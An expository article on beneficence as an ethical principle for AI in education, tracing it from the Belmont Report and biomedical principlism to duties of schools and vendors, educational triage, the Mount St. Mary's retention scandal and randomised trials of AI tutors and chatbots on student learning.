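# Beneficence as an ethical principle for using AI in education

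## What beneficence means and how it came to be applied to AI in education

Beneficence is the duty to act for the good of others, which includes preventing harm to them and removing harm they already suffer. The term is used mainly in bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and the life sciences, where doctors, researchers and ethics committees have treated it since the 1970s as one of a handful of principles for thinking through hard cases. Writers on educational technology have since applied it to software that tutors students, marks their essays, predicts which of them will drop out, or tries to detect whether a machine wrote their homework. Under this principle, such software must not only work as its makers intended but also benefit students enough to justify any harm it causes.

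In everyday English, "beneficence" suggests charity that people are free to give or withhold, but ethicists usually mean something more binding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* describes a principle of beneficence as a moral obligation to help others further "their important and legitimate interests", often by preventing or removing harms. Benevolence is the character trait of being disposed to help. The obligation has limits. Most people would expect a passer-by to hold a heavy door for someone who cannot manage it, but nobody can demand that a doctor walk unprotected into an epidemic. Philosophers still disagree about where between these two cases the obligation ends.

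Cullity's *Beneficence* defines beneficence as *appropriately* furthering the welfare of others, so helpers have to choose a kind of welfare that is theirs to promote and promote it in the right way. A parent who writes a child's essay gives the child the finished essay she wants, but helps her in the wrong way.

### The Belmont Report

In 1974 the US Congress set up a national commission to identify the ethical principles that should govern research on human beings. Congress was responding to a record of abuse. Nazi doctors had experimented on concentration-camp prisoners. In the United States, researchers in the Tuskegee syphilis study had observed the disease in poor rural Black men and withheld effective treatment long after it became generally available. Codes of research ethics already existed, but the commissioners thought that specific rules often failed to cover complicated situations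 and sometimes conflicted. They wanted broader principles that people could use to write, criticise and interpret the rules.

The commissioners met for four days in February 1976 at the Belmont Conference Center, and monthly over nearly four years. The US health department published their report in the Federal Register in April 1979 and still hosts it under the title *Read the Belmont Report*. The commission named three principles and tied each to a practical requirement. Respect for persons requires informed consent, beneficence requires an assessment of risks and benefits, and justice requires the fair selection of research subjects.

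The Belmont Report defines beneficence as an obligation, while noting that people often understand the word to mean charity. It gives two rules, "do not harm" and "maximize possible benefits and minimize possible harms", so its definition of beneficence includes avoiding harm.

The rules can conflict. The physiologist Claude Bernard had held that a researcher should not injure one person whatever the benefit to others, but learning what injures people may itself expose people to risk. The commission saw the problem as deciding when a benefit is worth pursuing despite the risk and when to forgo it, and acknowledged that the principle does not always settle the matter. Some people argued that no one should run studies that put children at more than minimal risk with no prospect of directly benefiting them. Others replied that such a ban would rule out research of great value to children in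 the future. Both sides appealed to beneficence, and the commission did not resolve the disagreement.

The commission also wrote the Belmont Report for research, a narrower scope than the report's later fame suggests. It distinguished research from ordinary practice, which it defined as things a professional does solely to help a particular person and with a reasonable expectation of success. In a footnote, it declined to make policy on social experimentation because the problems there might differ substantially. Giving every pupil in a school a chatbot is closer to practice, or to a social experiment, than to a clinical trial, so the Belmont rules apply to it by analogy.

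### The four principles

While the commission was at work, the philosopher Tom Beauchamp and James Childress were drafting a list of principles for medicine as a whole, which they published in 1979 as *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. In the opening chapter of *Principles of Health Care Ethics* (2007), edited by Ashcroft, Dawson and colleagues, Beauchamp recalls that doctors had long judged what would benefit the patient, and that he and Childress wanted medicine to give more weight to patients' own decisions and to social justice. Beauchamp (1994), in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, illustrates the older view by quoting the British physician Thomas Percival, who wrote in 1803 that a patient's right to the truth lapsed if a truthful answer might prove fatal to them.

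Beauchamp and Childress group their principles under four headings:

- respect for autonomy: respecting people's capacity to make their own decisions;
- non-maleficence: not causing harm;
- beneficence: preventing harm, providing benefits, and balancing benefits against risks and costs;
- justice: distributing benefits, risks and costs fairly.

*Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that can make germs more dangerous, explains that Beauchamp and Childress split what the Belmont commission had called beneficence into two principles. Only the duty not to cause harm became a separate principle, while the duty to prevent harm from other sources remained part of beneficence.

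There are reasons to keep beneficence separate from the duty not to cause harm. Everyone must follow a rule against causing harm, towards everyone, and the law can often punish those who break it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rules of beneficence require positive action, allow some partiality, and rarely if ever give grounds for punishing those who fall short. If a college declines to buy a tutoring program that would have rescued a dozen failing students, it has not harmed them, though it may have failed in beneficence. If it disciplines an honest student because its software wrongly marked her essay as machine-written, it has harmed her, and better tutoring for her classmates does not make up for that. Both versions of the principle are in use, so a reader who finds "beneficence" in a school's AI policy needs to check whether it includes the duty not to cause harm.

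### How principlism works in a case

Principlism is the method of applying and balancing a few general principles. Two of its critics, K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert, named it. Each principle is binding unless a stronger obligation outweighs it in a particular case. The University of Washington's *Principles of Bioethics* credits this idea to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who called such obligations *prima facie* duties; a person's actual duty is the one that is strongest after weighing all of them. Beauchamp wants the principles to be stronger than rules of thumb and weaker than absolute commands.

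An adult Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion on religious grounds even when they need it to live. "Benefit the patient" and "respect the patient's autonomy" are both good advice, but they are too broad to give the doctor much guidance. The doctor begins by filling in each principle's details until it can guide action, which Beauchamp, following the philosopher Henry Richardson, calls specification. Respect for autonomy might become "do not give a treatment that a competent adult has refused with full knowledge of the consequences". Beneficence might become "recommend the transfusion, explain what is likely to happen without it, and offer the best treatment that uses no blood". The doctor can do all of these things, so much of the conflict is gone.

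The patient may still die, so the doctor has to balance, which means reasoning about which norm should prevail when two of them still conflict. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Principlism in Biomedical Ethics* (2021) describes a case of this kind and notes that doctors may honour such a refusal even if it leads to death. According to Macklin, the bioethicist Raanan Gillon judged that treating the patient without blood was not expensive enough to justify overriding the patient's wishes, and that justice, in the sense of rights and of law, also favoured honouring them.

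The case changes if the patient is a small child whose parents refuse the transfusion on the child's behalf. The transfusion would still save a life, but the refusal is no longer the patient's own choice. *Compassionate Principlism* (Braus, 2024) recounts Beauchamp's view that the doctor must give the blood. The Belmont commissioners had allowed for the same distinction when they wrote that the capacity for self-determination matures over a person's life, and that respect for the immature may require protecting them. This distinction matters for schools because most of the people concerned are children.

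Critics doubt that this is a method at all. Clouser and Gert objected that no moral theory ties the principles together, so they don't yield clear and consistent rules. As a result, Braus argues, the person deciding has to bring in outside values when principles conflict. One remedy would be to rank autonomy first, but some have complained that this exports an Anglo-American bias to cultures that give more weight to family and community. Gillon regards the lack of a fixed ranking as a major advantage. Braus would rather redefine beneficence as a duty to reduce unnecessary suffering and use that duty to settle conflicts.

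The transfusion case partly supports the critics. The four principles do not determine how much a religious conviction weighs against a life, and Beauchamp and Childress accept a "measure of disunity, conflict, and ambiguity". But a doctor who works through the case has to say which fact separates the adult from the child, and other people can then dispute that fact or the weight the doctor gave it. This gives them much more to examine than a bare appeal to the patient's good, which Percival could use to justify a lie.

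### From medicine to AI

By the late 2010s, companies, governments and learned societies had issued many sets of principles for AI. In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) synthesised existing principles into five. In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) then compared six prominent statements, including the Asilomar AI Principles, the Montreal Declaration and a code proposed by a committee of the UK House of Lords. They found that the 47 principles in these statements all fitted under the four principles of bioethics and a new one, explicability. They thought bioethics was the natural model because, of all the branches of applied ethics, it most resembles digital ethics in dealing with new kinds of agents, patients and environments.

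Explicability covers both how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works. Floridi and Cowls argue that the other principles depend on knowing this, since nobody can tell whether a system is beneficent without understanding what good or harm it does. They also note that in medicine it is usually clear who is the doctor and who is the patient, but with AI the roles are harder to separate. A small group of people builds systems that change daily life for almost everyone else, and the same person may prescribe the technology in one setting and receive it in another. A teacher who runs essays through a grading program that the school district chose is in both positions at once.

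The three lists line up as follows.

| What people owe one another | Belmont Report | Beauchamp and Childress | Floridi and Cowls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for their decisions | Respect for persons | Respect for autonomy | Autonomy |
| Doing them good | Beneficence | Beneficence | Beneficence |
| Not causing them harm | Beneficence | Non-maleficence | Non-maleficence |
| Fair shares | Justice | Justice | Justice |
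| Intelligible systems that someone answers for | No separate principle | No separate principle | Explicability |

The statements agree less than they appear to in the table. Under beneficence, the Montreal drafters wanted AI to promote "the well-being of all sentient creatures", the Lords committee wrote of the common good, and a European advisory group included a good environment for future generations. A tutoring system that raises exam results but uses a lot of electricity does well by one of these standards but may not by another. Floridi and Cowls acknowledge that the statements often use similar terms for different things, and that all six came either from global initiatives or from Western liberal democracies. They also selected only documents about AI's impact on society as a whole, excluding any written for a particular sector, so no statement about schools or universities went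 into the five principles.

### From AI to education

Learning analytics, the collection and analysis of student data to understand and support learning, raised the same questions of beneficence at universities well before students had chatbots. A university that records grades, attendance and visits to the course website may be able to estimate by mid-term which students are likely to fail. It must then decide whether it owes those students help, and what it owes the students it was wrong about. Learning analytics also falls on both sides of the Belmont commissioners' distinction between research and practice, since staff may study student data to learn something general and then intervene with the same students.

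In *The Ethics of AI in Education*, Porayska-Pomsta, Holmes and Nemorin (2024) presented Floridi and Cowls's five principles to the researchers who design educational AI, who they thought needed them. They argue that these researchers had long seen their field as inherently good and assumed that their good intentions passed automatically into their software. The researchers also trusted the wider education system to catch any ill effects and took for granted that the technology could promote social justice. Much of their confidence rested on the "2-sigma effect" studies that the psychologist Benjamin Bloom published in 1984, which suggested that one-to-one tutoring could produce enormous gains. Porayska-Pomsta and colleagues point out that a tool that fits neatly into existing schooling may still carry over an unethical practice.

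Porayska-Pomsta and colleagues acknowledge that the principles lack concreteness, because Floridi and Cowls wrote them to apply in every domain, and that there is little guidance on how to act on them in a particular design. People with different interests in a system may also disagree about whether it is beneficent. In the terms of principlism, the principles that educators had adopted from medicine still needed specification. Reviewers and professional bodies have still taken up the vocabulary. A 2023 review scored studies for beneficence, and in 2025 a working group of EDUCAUSE, a US higher-education technology association, issued ethical guidelines for AI.

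### The uses of AI with students

"AI in education" covers tools that affect students in quite different ways. Tutoring programs and chatbots work directly with students. An older tutoring system leads the student through exercises in a set subject and chooses each problem based on earlier answers. A general chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate more text. It can explain a proof, quiz the student on it or write it out. The student largely decides which of these it does, so some students can learn from the same program that others use to avoid learning.

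Grading and feedback programs return a mark, comments or both on a piece of work, and a teacher sometimes checks the result. A student can lose a place on a course because of a bad final mark, while a bad comment on a draft causes some confusion and wasted time.

A model that predicts failure learns from past students' records which patterns came before failing or dropping out. It then flags current students with similar patterns as at risk. The flag does nothing for a student until somebody acts on it. An adviser might phone to offer help, or might quietly steer the student towards an easier degree.

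Detectors estimate from the text alone whether AI wrote a piece of submitted work, so they give no direct evidence of how the student produced it. Unlike most of these uses, detection is seldom meant to benefit the person it examines. A correct result mostly protects other students, whose honest marks would otherwise lose value, while a false positive harms a student whose honest work is flagged as written by AI.

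Judging whether any of these tools benefits students requires measurement as well as argument. A randomised trial assigns students by chance to use a tool or go without it, so a later difference between the groups is unlikely to come from who chose to use it. A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread around their average, and is used as a unit for the size of an effect. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.2 SD moves a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile. Bloom's two sigma is a gain of 2 SD, which would move the same student to about the 98th percentile.

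## Who owes students a duty of beneficence

When a university's model flags a student as likely to fail, her lecturer, the university, the company that sold the model, and the developer of the chatbot she turns to for help could all act, but they do not all owe her the same duty.

### General and specific beneficence

Beauchamp and Childress distinguish general beneficence, which people owe to anyone, from specific beneficence, which they owe to particular people such as their children, friends or patients. For example, a stranger who pulls a drowning child out of a pond shows general beneficence, while a teacher shows specific beneficence by staying late to explain fractions to one of his own pupils.

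Kelleher (2014), in *Beneficence, Justice, and Health Care*, argues that only specific beneficence gives the other person a claim to help. A child has such a claim on her parent. If explorers found a billion intelligent creatures on Venus, we might have good moral reasons to help them, but none of them could complain that we had withheld something we owed them. Claims vary in strength, and a friend's is weaker than a child's. By this test, a student whose university ignores her has a grievance that an equally needy young person outside the university does not.

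Some philosophers reject the distinction. Gert, Culver and Clouser hold that helping people in general is an ideal, and that everyone may choose when to follow it and whom to help. They argue that duties to help come from roles such as doctor or nurse, and that grouping these varied duties under beneficence is "to substitute a slogan for substance". Kelleher replies that many role duties require someone to work out what is in another person's interests and then pursue it, which is what "beneficence" means. A lecturer who wants to help a failing student, for example, has to find out what is going wrong, while keeping a promise to return essays by Friday only requires returning them.

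The dispute changes little for teachers, since both sides agree that teachers must help their students. It matters more for companies, because if Gert and his colleagues are right, a developer with no role in a student's education only has to avoid harming her.

### Teachers, schools and universities

A teacher's duty of beneficence begins when he takes the job. Cullity argues that people who present themselves as members of a helping profession offer to serve some part of others' welfare, which entitles those others to expect conscientious service. A teacher cannot choose to teach only the pupils he likes, just as a nurse cannot choose which of her patients to look after.

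A teacher's job also limits the duty. Rulli and Millum (2014), in *Rescuing the duty to rescue*, point out that professionals must make greater sacrifices inside their field than outside it. A lifeguard, for example, has a heightened duty to swimmers, but not to people in burning buildings. A teacher must therefore do more for a pupil who cannot follow algebra than for one who has a toothache. If he has the class practise on a tutoring program, checking whether they are learning from it is still part of his job.

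A school or university owes its duty to all its students. Rulli and Millum, who write mainly about government institutions, argue that an institution has primary responsibility for its own members and must divide its resources fairly among them. An institution can also spread the burden of helping, as when a university hires advisers so that no lecturer has to give up every weekend.

Institutions can also reduce the number of people who need rescuing. Rulli and Millum give the example of Indian states where children miss life-saving vaccines because public institutions work badly. If one first-year chemistry course produces two hundred at-risk flags every autumn, the university should probably examine the course before hiring more people to call the students.

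### Vendors and model developers

It is harder to say whether companies owe students a duty of beneficence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a customer who wants sprinklers for his evergreens because he loves how the sprinklers look, although only a drip hose would water the roots. Salespeople have not traditionally thought it their job to dissuade such a customer, whose mistake harms only his own trees. But when a school district buys a tutoring program for its attractive progress charts and the program teaches very little, the mistake wastes the time of pupils who did not choose the program and often cannot refuse it.

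The economist Milton Friedman held that a company's managers should serve its shareholders. Stakeholder theorists reply that managers also have obligations to customers, employees and others the business affects. Mejia (2021), in *Which Duties of Beneficence Should Agents Discharge on Behalf of Principals?*, argues that managers have some duties to help others even on the shareholder view. Managers may do for shareholders only what the shareholders could rightly do themselves, so they should ask what *moral* shareholders would want.

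Mejia then distinguishes discretion, the freedom to decide whether to help on a particular occasion, from latitude, the freedom to decide how to help and whom. Duties of charity allow both, and managers need not fulfil them on the shareholders' behalf. Managers must, however, fulfil duties of rescue, which allow neither. Giving free licences to poor schools would be charity, but responding when a student tells a chatbot that she is about to kill herself looks much more like rescue.

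This still leaves out help with learning, which is most of what students need from educational software. Whether a company owes them that help depends partly on how it presents its product. A developer that offers a general chatbot to the public may not know that a given user is a student, but one that advertises its chatbot as a tutor invites students to rely on it for their education. Cullity was writing about professions, and software development is not a profession in his sense, but by the same reasoning, those students have at least some entitlement to a product designed to teach.

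A school cannot pass its duty to a vendor, and a vendor's failure does not excuse the school that chose it. *Ethics and Learning Analytics* (Prinsloo and Slade, 2017) reports a legal analysis by Engelfriet and colleagues concluding that a university keeps final responsibility and oversight when it subcontracts to software developers. Vendors may have legal duties as well.

### When helping is obligatory

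Beauchamp and Childress set conditions under which one person must help another even without a special relationship. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, helping is obligatory when:

1. the other person is at risk of significant loss or damage to a basic interest;
2. the helper's action, alone or with others, is necessary to prevent it;
3. the action is likely to prevent it;
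4. the action does not impose significant risks, costs or burdens on the helper;
5. the expected benefit outweighs whatever burden the helper is likely to bear.

Suppose a university's model flags a first-year student in week six as likely to fail. Whether she risks a significant loss depends on what she would fail. A bad mark in an optional course is a disappointment, but leaving university with debts and no degree could affect her income for decades. The model can be wrong about her, but this condition requires only a risk of loss.

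The university's help may not be necessary, because the student might recover on her own or already have a tutor. But often nobody outside the university knows that she is in trouble, and her lecturer and adviser may each assume that the other has written to her. The words "alone or with others" mean that neither can use the other as an excuse if their combined action is necessary.

The condition that help must be likely to succeed is harder to meet. In *The Remarkable Unresponsiveness of College Students to Nudging*, Oreopoulos and Petronijevic (2019) tested online exercises and text-message coaching on nearly 25,000 students at three campuses. Some of the coaching improved study time and mental health, but nothing they tried significantly improved academic results, even among students at greater risk of dropping out. An automatic email telling our student to visit the learning centre would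 let the university record that it had acted, but it would probably not meet this condition.

More intensive support can raise graduation rates. *Doubling Graduation Rates* (Scrivener et al., 2015) reported a randomised trial of a scheme at the City University of New York that gave low-income community-college students a dedicated adviser, tutoring, free travel and help with tuition. After three years, 40 per cent of them had graduated, against 22 per cent of the comparison group. Staff did not use a predictive model to select the students, so the trial does not show how much flagging students with such a model would add to the benefit of support.

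That scheme cost roughly $16,000 more per student over three years than the usual services, so the condition about cost is relevant. Rulli and Millum doubt that this condition is right even for individuals. Many people think that a man would have to push his expensive sports car in front of a train if doing so could save a child on the line. For an institution, they prefer a limit based on fairness, because money spent on one member is unavailable to others who also have a claim on it.

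The benefit may still outweigh the burden. In New York, the scheme produced so many extra graduates that each degree cost less than it did under the usual services. But a university that accepts this may not have the money to run such a scheme this year.

The conditions do not clearly oblige the university to help the student, because the cheap help it could easily give doesn't seem to work and the help that works is expensive. A stranger could reasonably do no more, but the university has admitted her and taken her fees, so it owes her specific beneficence. It therefore has to look harder for help that works and accept a higher cost.

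### The obligation to act

Prinsloo and Slade made a stronger case for helping in *An Elephant in the Learning Analytics Room* (2017), a conference paper on what universities must do once they have analysed student data. They derive an obligation to act from the university's mandate to teach effectively and from its fiduciary duty to give students an ethical environment in which they can succeed. A fiduciary duty is a duty to act in the interests of someone who has entrusted something to you. Before analysing its data, the university might have pleaded ignorance, but once it knows that a student is at risk, doing nothing is a choice not to help.

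If knowledge creates the obligation, a university could avoid it by not looking. Genomics has a similar problem, because researchers who sequence a volunteer's genes may be able to find a dangerous mutation unrelated to their study. Some ethicists say that researchers must report such mutations if they come across them but need not search for them. *Why genomics researchers are sometimes morally required to hunt for secondary findings* argues that the duty to rescue can include a duty to look, and gives the example of a walker on a bridge who hears someone calling from the river. It would be strange if she could escape her duty by not looking over the side.

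*Addressing Incidental Findings in Neuroimaging Studies* argues that the duty of easy rescue is a poor guide for researchers when a volunteer's brain scan happens to show something unusual. Its subtitle describes such cases as "Never Easy, Rarely Rescue". An at-risk flag on a student is more like the unusual scan than a drowning person's cry for help, because it shows that something may be wrong without showing what, and there may be no good way to help. A university still has a stronger reason to look for problems than a brain researcher does, because its purpose is to help students learn. The Open University in Britain accepted a responsibility of this kind in its 2014 policy on student data, which commits it to using the data for students' benefit where feasible.

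Prinsloo and Slade also recognised practical limits on the obligation to act. Departments do not always share information or agree on who should respond, funding is short, and students at risk often ignore offers of help. Workload also limits what staff can do, since a tutor who receives forty flags on a Monday cannot have forty careful conversations that week, and the hours she spends on them take time away from her teaching.

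These are good reasons to limit what any one tutor must do, but weaker reasons to limit what the university must do, because it decides how many tutors to employ and whether to buy the model. If students do not answer emails, that may be a reason to contact them another way.

### Educational triage

A university that accepts the obligation may still have more flagged students than it can help. Prinsloo and Slade (2014), in *Educational Triage in Open Distance Learning*, use the term educational triage for weighing how much an intervention would achieve against the number of students who need care, how much care they need and the resources available. Triage began in military medicine, where medical staff sort the wounded by urgency and prospects so that scarce treatment goes where it can save people.

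Suppose that a model flags 300 students as at risk of failing, and advisers have time to help 60. If the university chooses the 60 at highest risk, and help lowers each student's chance of failing from 90 to 85 per cent, it would prevent about three failures. If it chooses 60 students at moderate risk, and the same help lowers their chance from 50 to 30 per cent, it would prevent about twelve. A model that predicts who will fail does not by itself predict who will respond to help, so a university that works down its list from the top may waste much of its advisers' time.

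Choosing whom to help by the number of failures prevented gives nothing to the students at highest risk, who may be the ones earlier schools served worst. Kelleher quotes a similar example from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. A family buys the house with the most total bedroom space it can afford, knowing that the youngest child will get a miserable, dark little room. The family has maximized the total space but has not shown equal concern for its members.

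Prinsloo and Slade offered principles for such decisions, which they called a compass rather than a detailed map. Their later summary of the framework includes respect for students' autonomy, acting in the student's best interest, and distributive justice, which requires the university to recognise that demographic characteristics affect the support students receive. These principles do not determine how the sixty places should be allocated, but they count against a rule based only on the number of passes.

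Prinsloo and Slade ask whether a medical idea belongs in education, and cite the educational theorist Gert Biesta's doubts about moving concepts between the two fields. Unlike a battlefield surgeon, who cannot bring in more surgeons, a university sets its advising budget every year, so a shortage of advisers that lasts for a decade is partly the university's own choice.

Schools may also choose which students to help based on the school's interests rather than the students'. In *Below the Bubble* (2005), the sociologist Jennifer Booher-Jennings described a Texas elementary school where teachers concentrated on "bubble kids", the pupils just below the pass mark on the state test, because helping them pass was the easiest way to raise the school's rating. Pupils whom the teachers thought unlikely to pass got less help.

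### Mount St. Mary's University

When a struggling student stays, both she and the university usually gain. She gets closer to a degree, and the university keeps her fees and reports a higher retention rate, the share of first-year students who return for a second year. But a university can also raise that rate by getting likely dropouts to leave before it counts them.

In 2015 Simon Newman, the president of Mount St. Mary's, a small Catholic university in Maryland, planned to use a survey of incoming freshmen to help identify those who were unlikely to succeed, so that the university could encourage them to leave. The survey's introduction described it as a way for students to learn about themselves, with no wrong answers. In an email, Newman wrote that his short-term goal was for 20 to 25 people to leave by September 25, when the university would finalize the enrolment figures it had to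 report. He expected this to raise retention by four or five percentage points. When a professor objected, Newman told him to stop thinking of freshmen as cuddly bunnies and said, "You just have to drown the bunnies." The student newspaper, the *Mountain Echo*, broke the story in January 2016, and the *Washington Post* and *Inside Higher Ed* also covered it.

Newman argued that a student who leaves in the first weeks with a refund avoids debt for a degree she will never finish. That could be true for some students, and an honest adviser might say it to one of them. But Newman chose a number and a date that had nothing to do with any student's needs, and the university did not tell students how it might use their answers. Good advice about leaving would have required first talking to those freshmen about their plans, their money and the help they wanted. Even a perfectly accurate prediction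 would not have fixed these problems, because the plan was to use it to improve the university's figures.

Staff who objected did not produce the list in time, and the university dismissed nobody under the plan. After the story appeared, Newman fired two professors, including the newspaper's adviser, then offered to reinstate them. The faculty voted 87 to 3 to ask him to resign, and he left at the end of February.

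### Whether medicine is the right model

Newman met resistance because some of the people around him believed that their jobs committed them to the students' good. Brent Mittelstadt, in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), argues that AI developers have much less of this behind them. Their principles closely resemble those of medical ethics, but Mittelstadt finds four differences between the two fields:

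- Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and have fiduciary duties to patients. Most AI developers work for companies that answer to shareholders, and they have no comparable duty to users.
- Medicine has a long professional history and detailed norms of good practice. AI development is not a single profession, and its codes are short and general.
- Medicine has tested ways of turning principles into practice, such as ethics committees and professional review. AI development has few proven methods.
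- Doctors can lose their licences and patients can sue them. Developers face much weaker legal and professional sanctions.

The argument is strong against the companies, but many students already use the software through schools, which have duties of care. In many countries, teachers also need a licence and follow a professional code. The field of learning analytics has also begun to develop its own methods. The Open University, for instance, consulted 50 students over three weeks while preparing its policy.

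A school's legal duty covers a pupil's safety more reliably than her learning. In *Peter W. v. San Francisco Unified School District* (1976), a young man sued because he had graduated from high school with the reading ability of a much younger child. The California Court of Appeal rejected the claim, partly because there was no agreed standard of good teaching to judge the school by. English law has gone further. In *Phelps v Hillingdon* (2000), the House of Lords held a local authority liable after its educational psychologist negligently failed to identify a girl's dyslexia. Courts may find it easier to judge a missed diagnosis than a year of bad teaching, and they could treat an ignored at-risk flag like either one.

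Schools do not share a single aim in the way Mittelstadt says doctors do. They teach pupils, but they also rank them for employers and universities, and many depend on enrolment for their income. Medicine's aims and licences did not always protect patients either, since the researchers in the Tuskegee study included licensed doctors. Stopping the president of Mount St. Mary's took reluctant colleagues, student journalists and a faculty vote, and university presidents have no licensing body that could have struck him off.

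A school can extend its duty of care to the software it buys by refusing tools whose makers cannot show what the tools do for students. It has no such control over a chatbot on a student's own phone. Mittelstadt's objection applies in full when the student uses that chatbot without a teacher involved and her school has no contract with the chatbot's developer.

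## What counts as a benefit: better work, more learning or greater well-being

A school cannot fulfil a duty to benefit its pupils until it has decided what counts as a benefit. Suppose a girl starts using a chatbot for her chemistry homework. Her homework marks rise from 60 to 85, she spends an hour less on it each week, and she likes chemistry more, but she fails the exam in June. Her parents, her teacher and the company that makes the chatbot could all agree that they ought to act for her good and still disagree about whether the chatbot benefited her.

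The story contains four possible benefits. Her homework marks measure assisted performance, which is how well a student does a task while using AI. The exam measures learning, which is what she can later do without AI. Her experience of studying includes how much she likes chemistry, how motivated she feels and how much she thinks she is learning. Her well-being is how her life is going more broadly, including her health, mood and friendships. The free hour might improve her well-being.

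Learning has the strongest claim to priority in a school. Cullity argued that helpers must choose a kind of welfare that is theirs to promote, and for teachers that is mainly learning. Sometimes, though, students only need to get something done with AI's help. A student who asks a chatbot to explain a confusing letter from the housing office has no reason to practise reading such letters. Some people would extend this to most schoolwork, arguing that graduates will always have AI available and that an exam without it tests a skill they will never use.

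One reply is that somebody has to notice when the AI is wrong. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani and colleagues, compares students to pilots, whom the US Federal Aviation Administration advised to use autopilot less because they were relying on it too much. This reply weakens as the models make fewer mistakes. A better reply is that later topics in a school subject depend on earlier ones. A student who never learned fractions will struggle to follow a chatbot's explanation of algebra, however good the explanation is, so what he can do alone affects what he can learn next with help.

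Learning is also the easiest of the four to misjudge while it is happening. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research for primary and secondary schools, describes what psychologists call desirable difficulties, challenges that make practice go worse and feel less effective but help people remember more and apply what they learned elsewhere. Anything that makes practice smoother may therefore remove the difficulty that was helping people learn.

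### Practising with AI and sitting the exam without it

In the autumn of 2023, Bastani and her colleagues measured assisted performance and learning separately at a large high school in Turkey. Nearly a thousand pupils in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised a set of problems, and then they sat an exam with books and laptops closed. Every exam problem closely resembled one they had just practised. The practice and the exam both counted towards their grades, so they had a reason to try at each.

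Only the practice differed between classes. The researchers assigned some classes to work with their textbooks and notes, some to use a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and some to use a tutor version. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. For the tutor version, teachers supplied each problem's solution and the mistakes pupils usually make, and the model had instructions to give hints without giving away the answer.

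| What pupils practised with | Practice score out of 100 | Exam score out of 100, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28 | 32 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Tutor version | 65 | 32 |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and lowered exam scores by 17 per cent. The tutor version raised practice scores by 127 per cent but did not change exam scores. A company could truthfully advertise that its tutor more than doubled pupils' practice scores, although the pupils had learned no more than classmates who used a textbook.

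Bastani and colleagues concluded that the harm arose because pupils had used the chatbot as a "crutch" and skipped the thinking. Another possible reason was that its errors had misled them. When the researchers asked GPT-4 "What is the answer?", the pupils' own most common message, it was right only 51 per cent of the time. If these errors were to blame, the harm should have been greatest on the exam problems whose practice versions the chatbot tended to get wrong. The researchers found no clear sign of this for errors of logic, which made up most of its mistakes, and only a weak one for slips of arithmetic. A more accurate chatbot would not have stopped pupils from skipping the thinking, and might have made the problem worse by rewarding those who copied.

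The exam came immediately after the practice, so the trial could not show what the pupils remembered by the end of the year.

### Tutoring, explaining and drafting

Other trials found that AI increased learning. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a tutor they had built for a Harvard physics course on 194 students. One week, half the students studied a lesson at home with the tutor while the rest learned the same material in class, and the next week they swapped. The median test score rose from 2.75 before the lessons to 3.5 after the class and 4.5 after the tutor. The typical student spent 49 minutes with the tutor, while the class took 60. The researchers estimated the difference in learning at 0.63 standard deviations or more, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 74th percentile.

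The comparator, or what the student would have had without the AI tool, was a good one. The class used active learning, in which students work on problems with an instructor's guidance instead of listening to a lecture. The AI tutor took students through the same problems one part at a time. It used worked solutions the researchers had written, so it did not depend on GPT-4 to get the physics right.

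The preprint's main claim was that students learned more than twice as much with the AI tutor as in class. The version published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, says they learned "significantly more in less time". The milder wording better fits the evidence, which came from two lessons with a short test after each. The preprint also reports 142 scores from the tutor's lessons and 174 from the classes. If the missing students were the less diligent ones, their absence would make the tutor look more effective than it was.

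The Harvard and Turkish tutors had similar designs, but only the Harvard tutor increased learning. Differences between the trials may explain this. The Harvard students were meeting the material for the first time, and the tutor replaced their class. The Turkish pupils were revising a topic their teacher had just gone over, and the alternative to the tutor was a textbook. The Harvard students were also older and had done very well at school. Nobody has run a trial that varies these factors one at a time, so the Harvard result is weak evidence about what a similar tutor would do for fifteen-year-olds.

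Ordinary chatbots can also help students learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half of the students were allowed to use any AI they liked, and about two-thirds of that half did. All the students then took a test without AI, and another about a week later. Those who had been allowed to use AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the rest on both tests, enough to move a median student to about the 61st percentile.

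Contractor and Reyes also read the students' conversations with ChatGPT, using a language model to sort them. About half of the students who used ChatGPT mainly had it explain things, and about a third mainly had it write for them.

| | Had AI explain | Had AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Essay quality with AI | +0.05 SD | +0.54 SD |
| Essay quality a week later, without AI | +0.22 SD | +0.02 SD |
| Test score on the day | +0.44 SD | +0.33 SD |
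| Test score a week later | +0.29 SD | +0.19 SD |

Students who had AI draft for them handed in much better essays, but a week later they wrote no better than students who had never had AI. Those who had it explain showed the opposite pattern. However, the students chose how to use AI, the groups were small, and neither of the later gains among those who had it explain was statistically significant. The contrast is a good hypothesis, but testing it requires a trial that randomly assigns students to ask for either explanations or drafts.

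The Middlebury students also had little to gain by finishing early, because they had to stay in the session for at least 50 minutes. Those with AI studied for about as long as those without, and used the time they saved on drafting to read and search. Contractor and Reyes point out that students at home decide for themselves how long to work, and many use AI to save time. Their trial measured how much AI adds to half an hour of study, so it could not show whether students with AI would still choose to study that long.

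### Homework outsourcing

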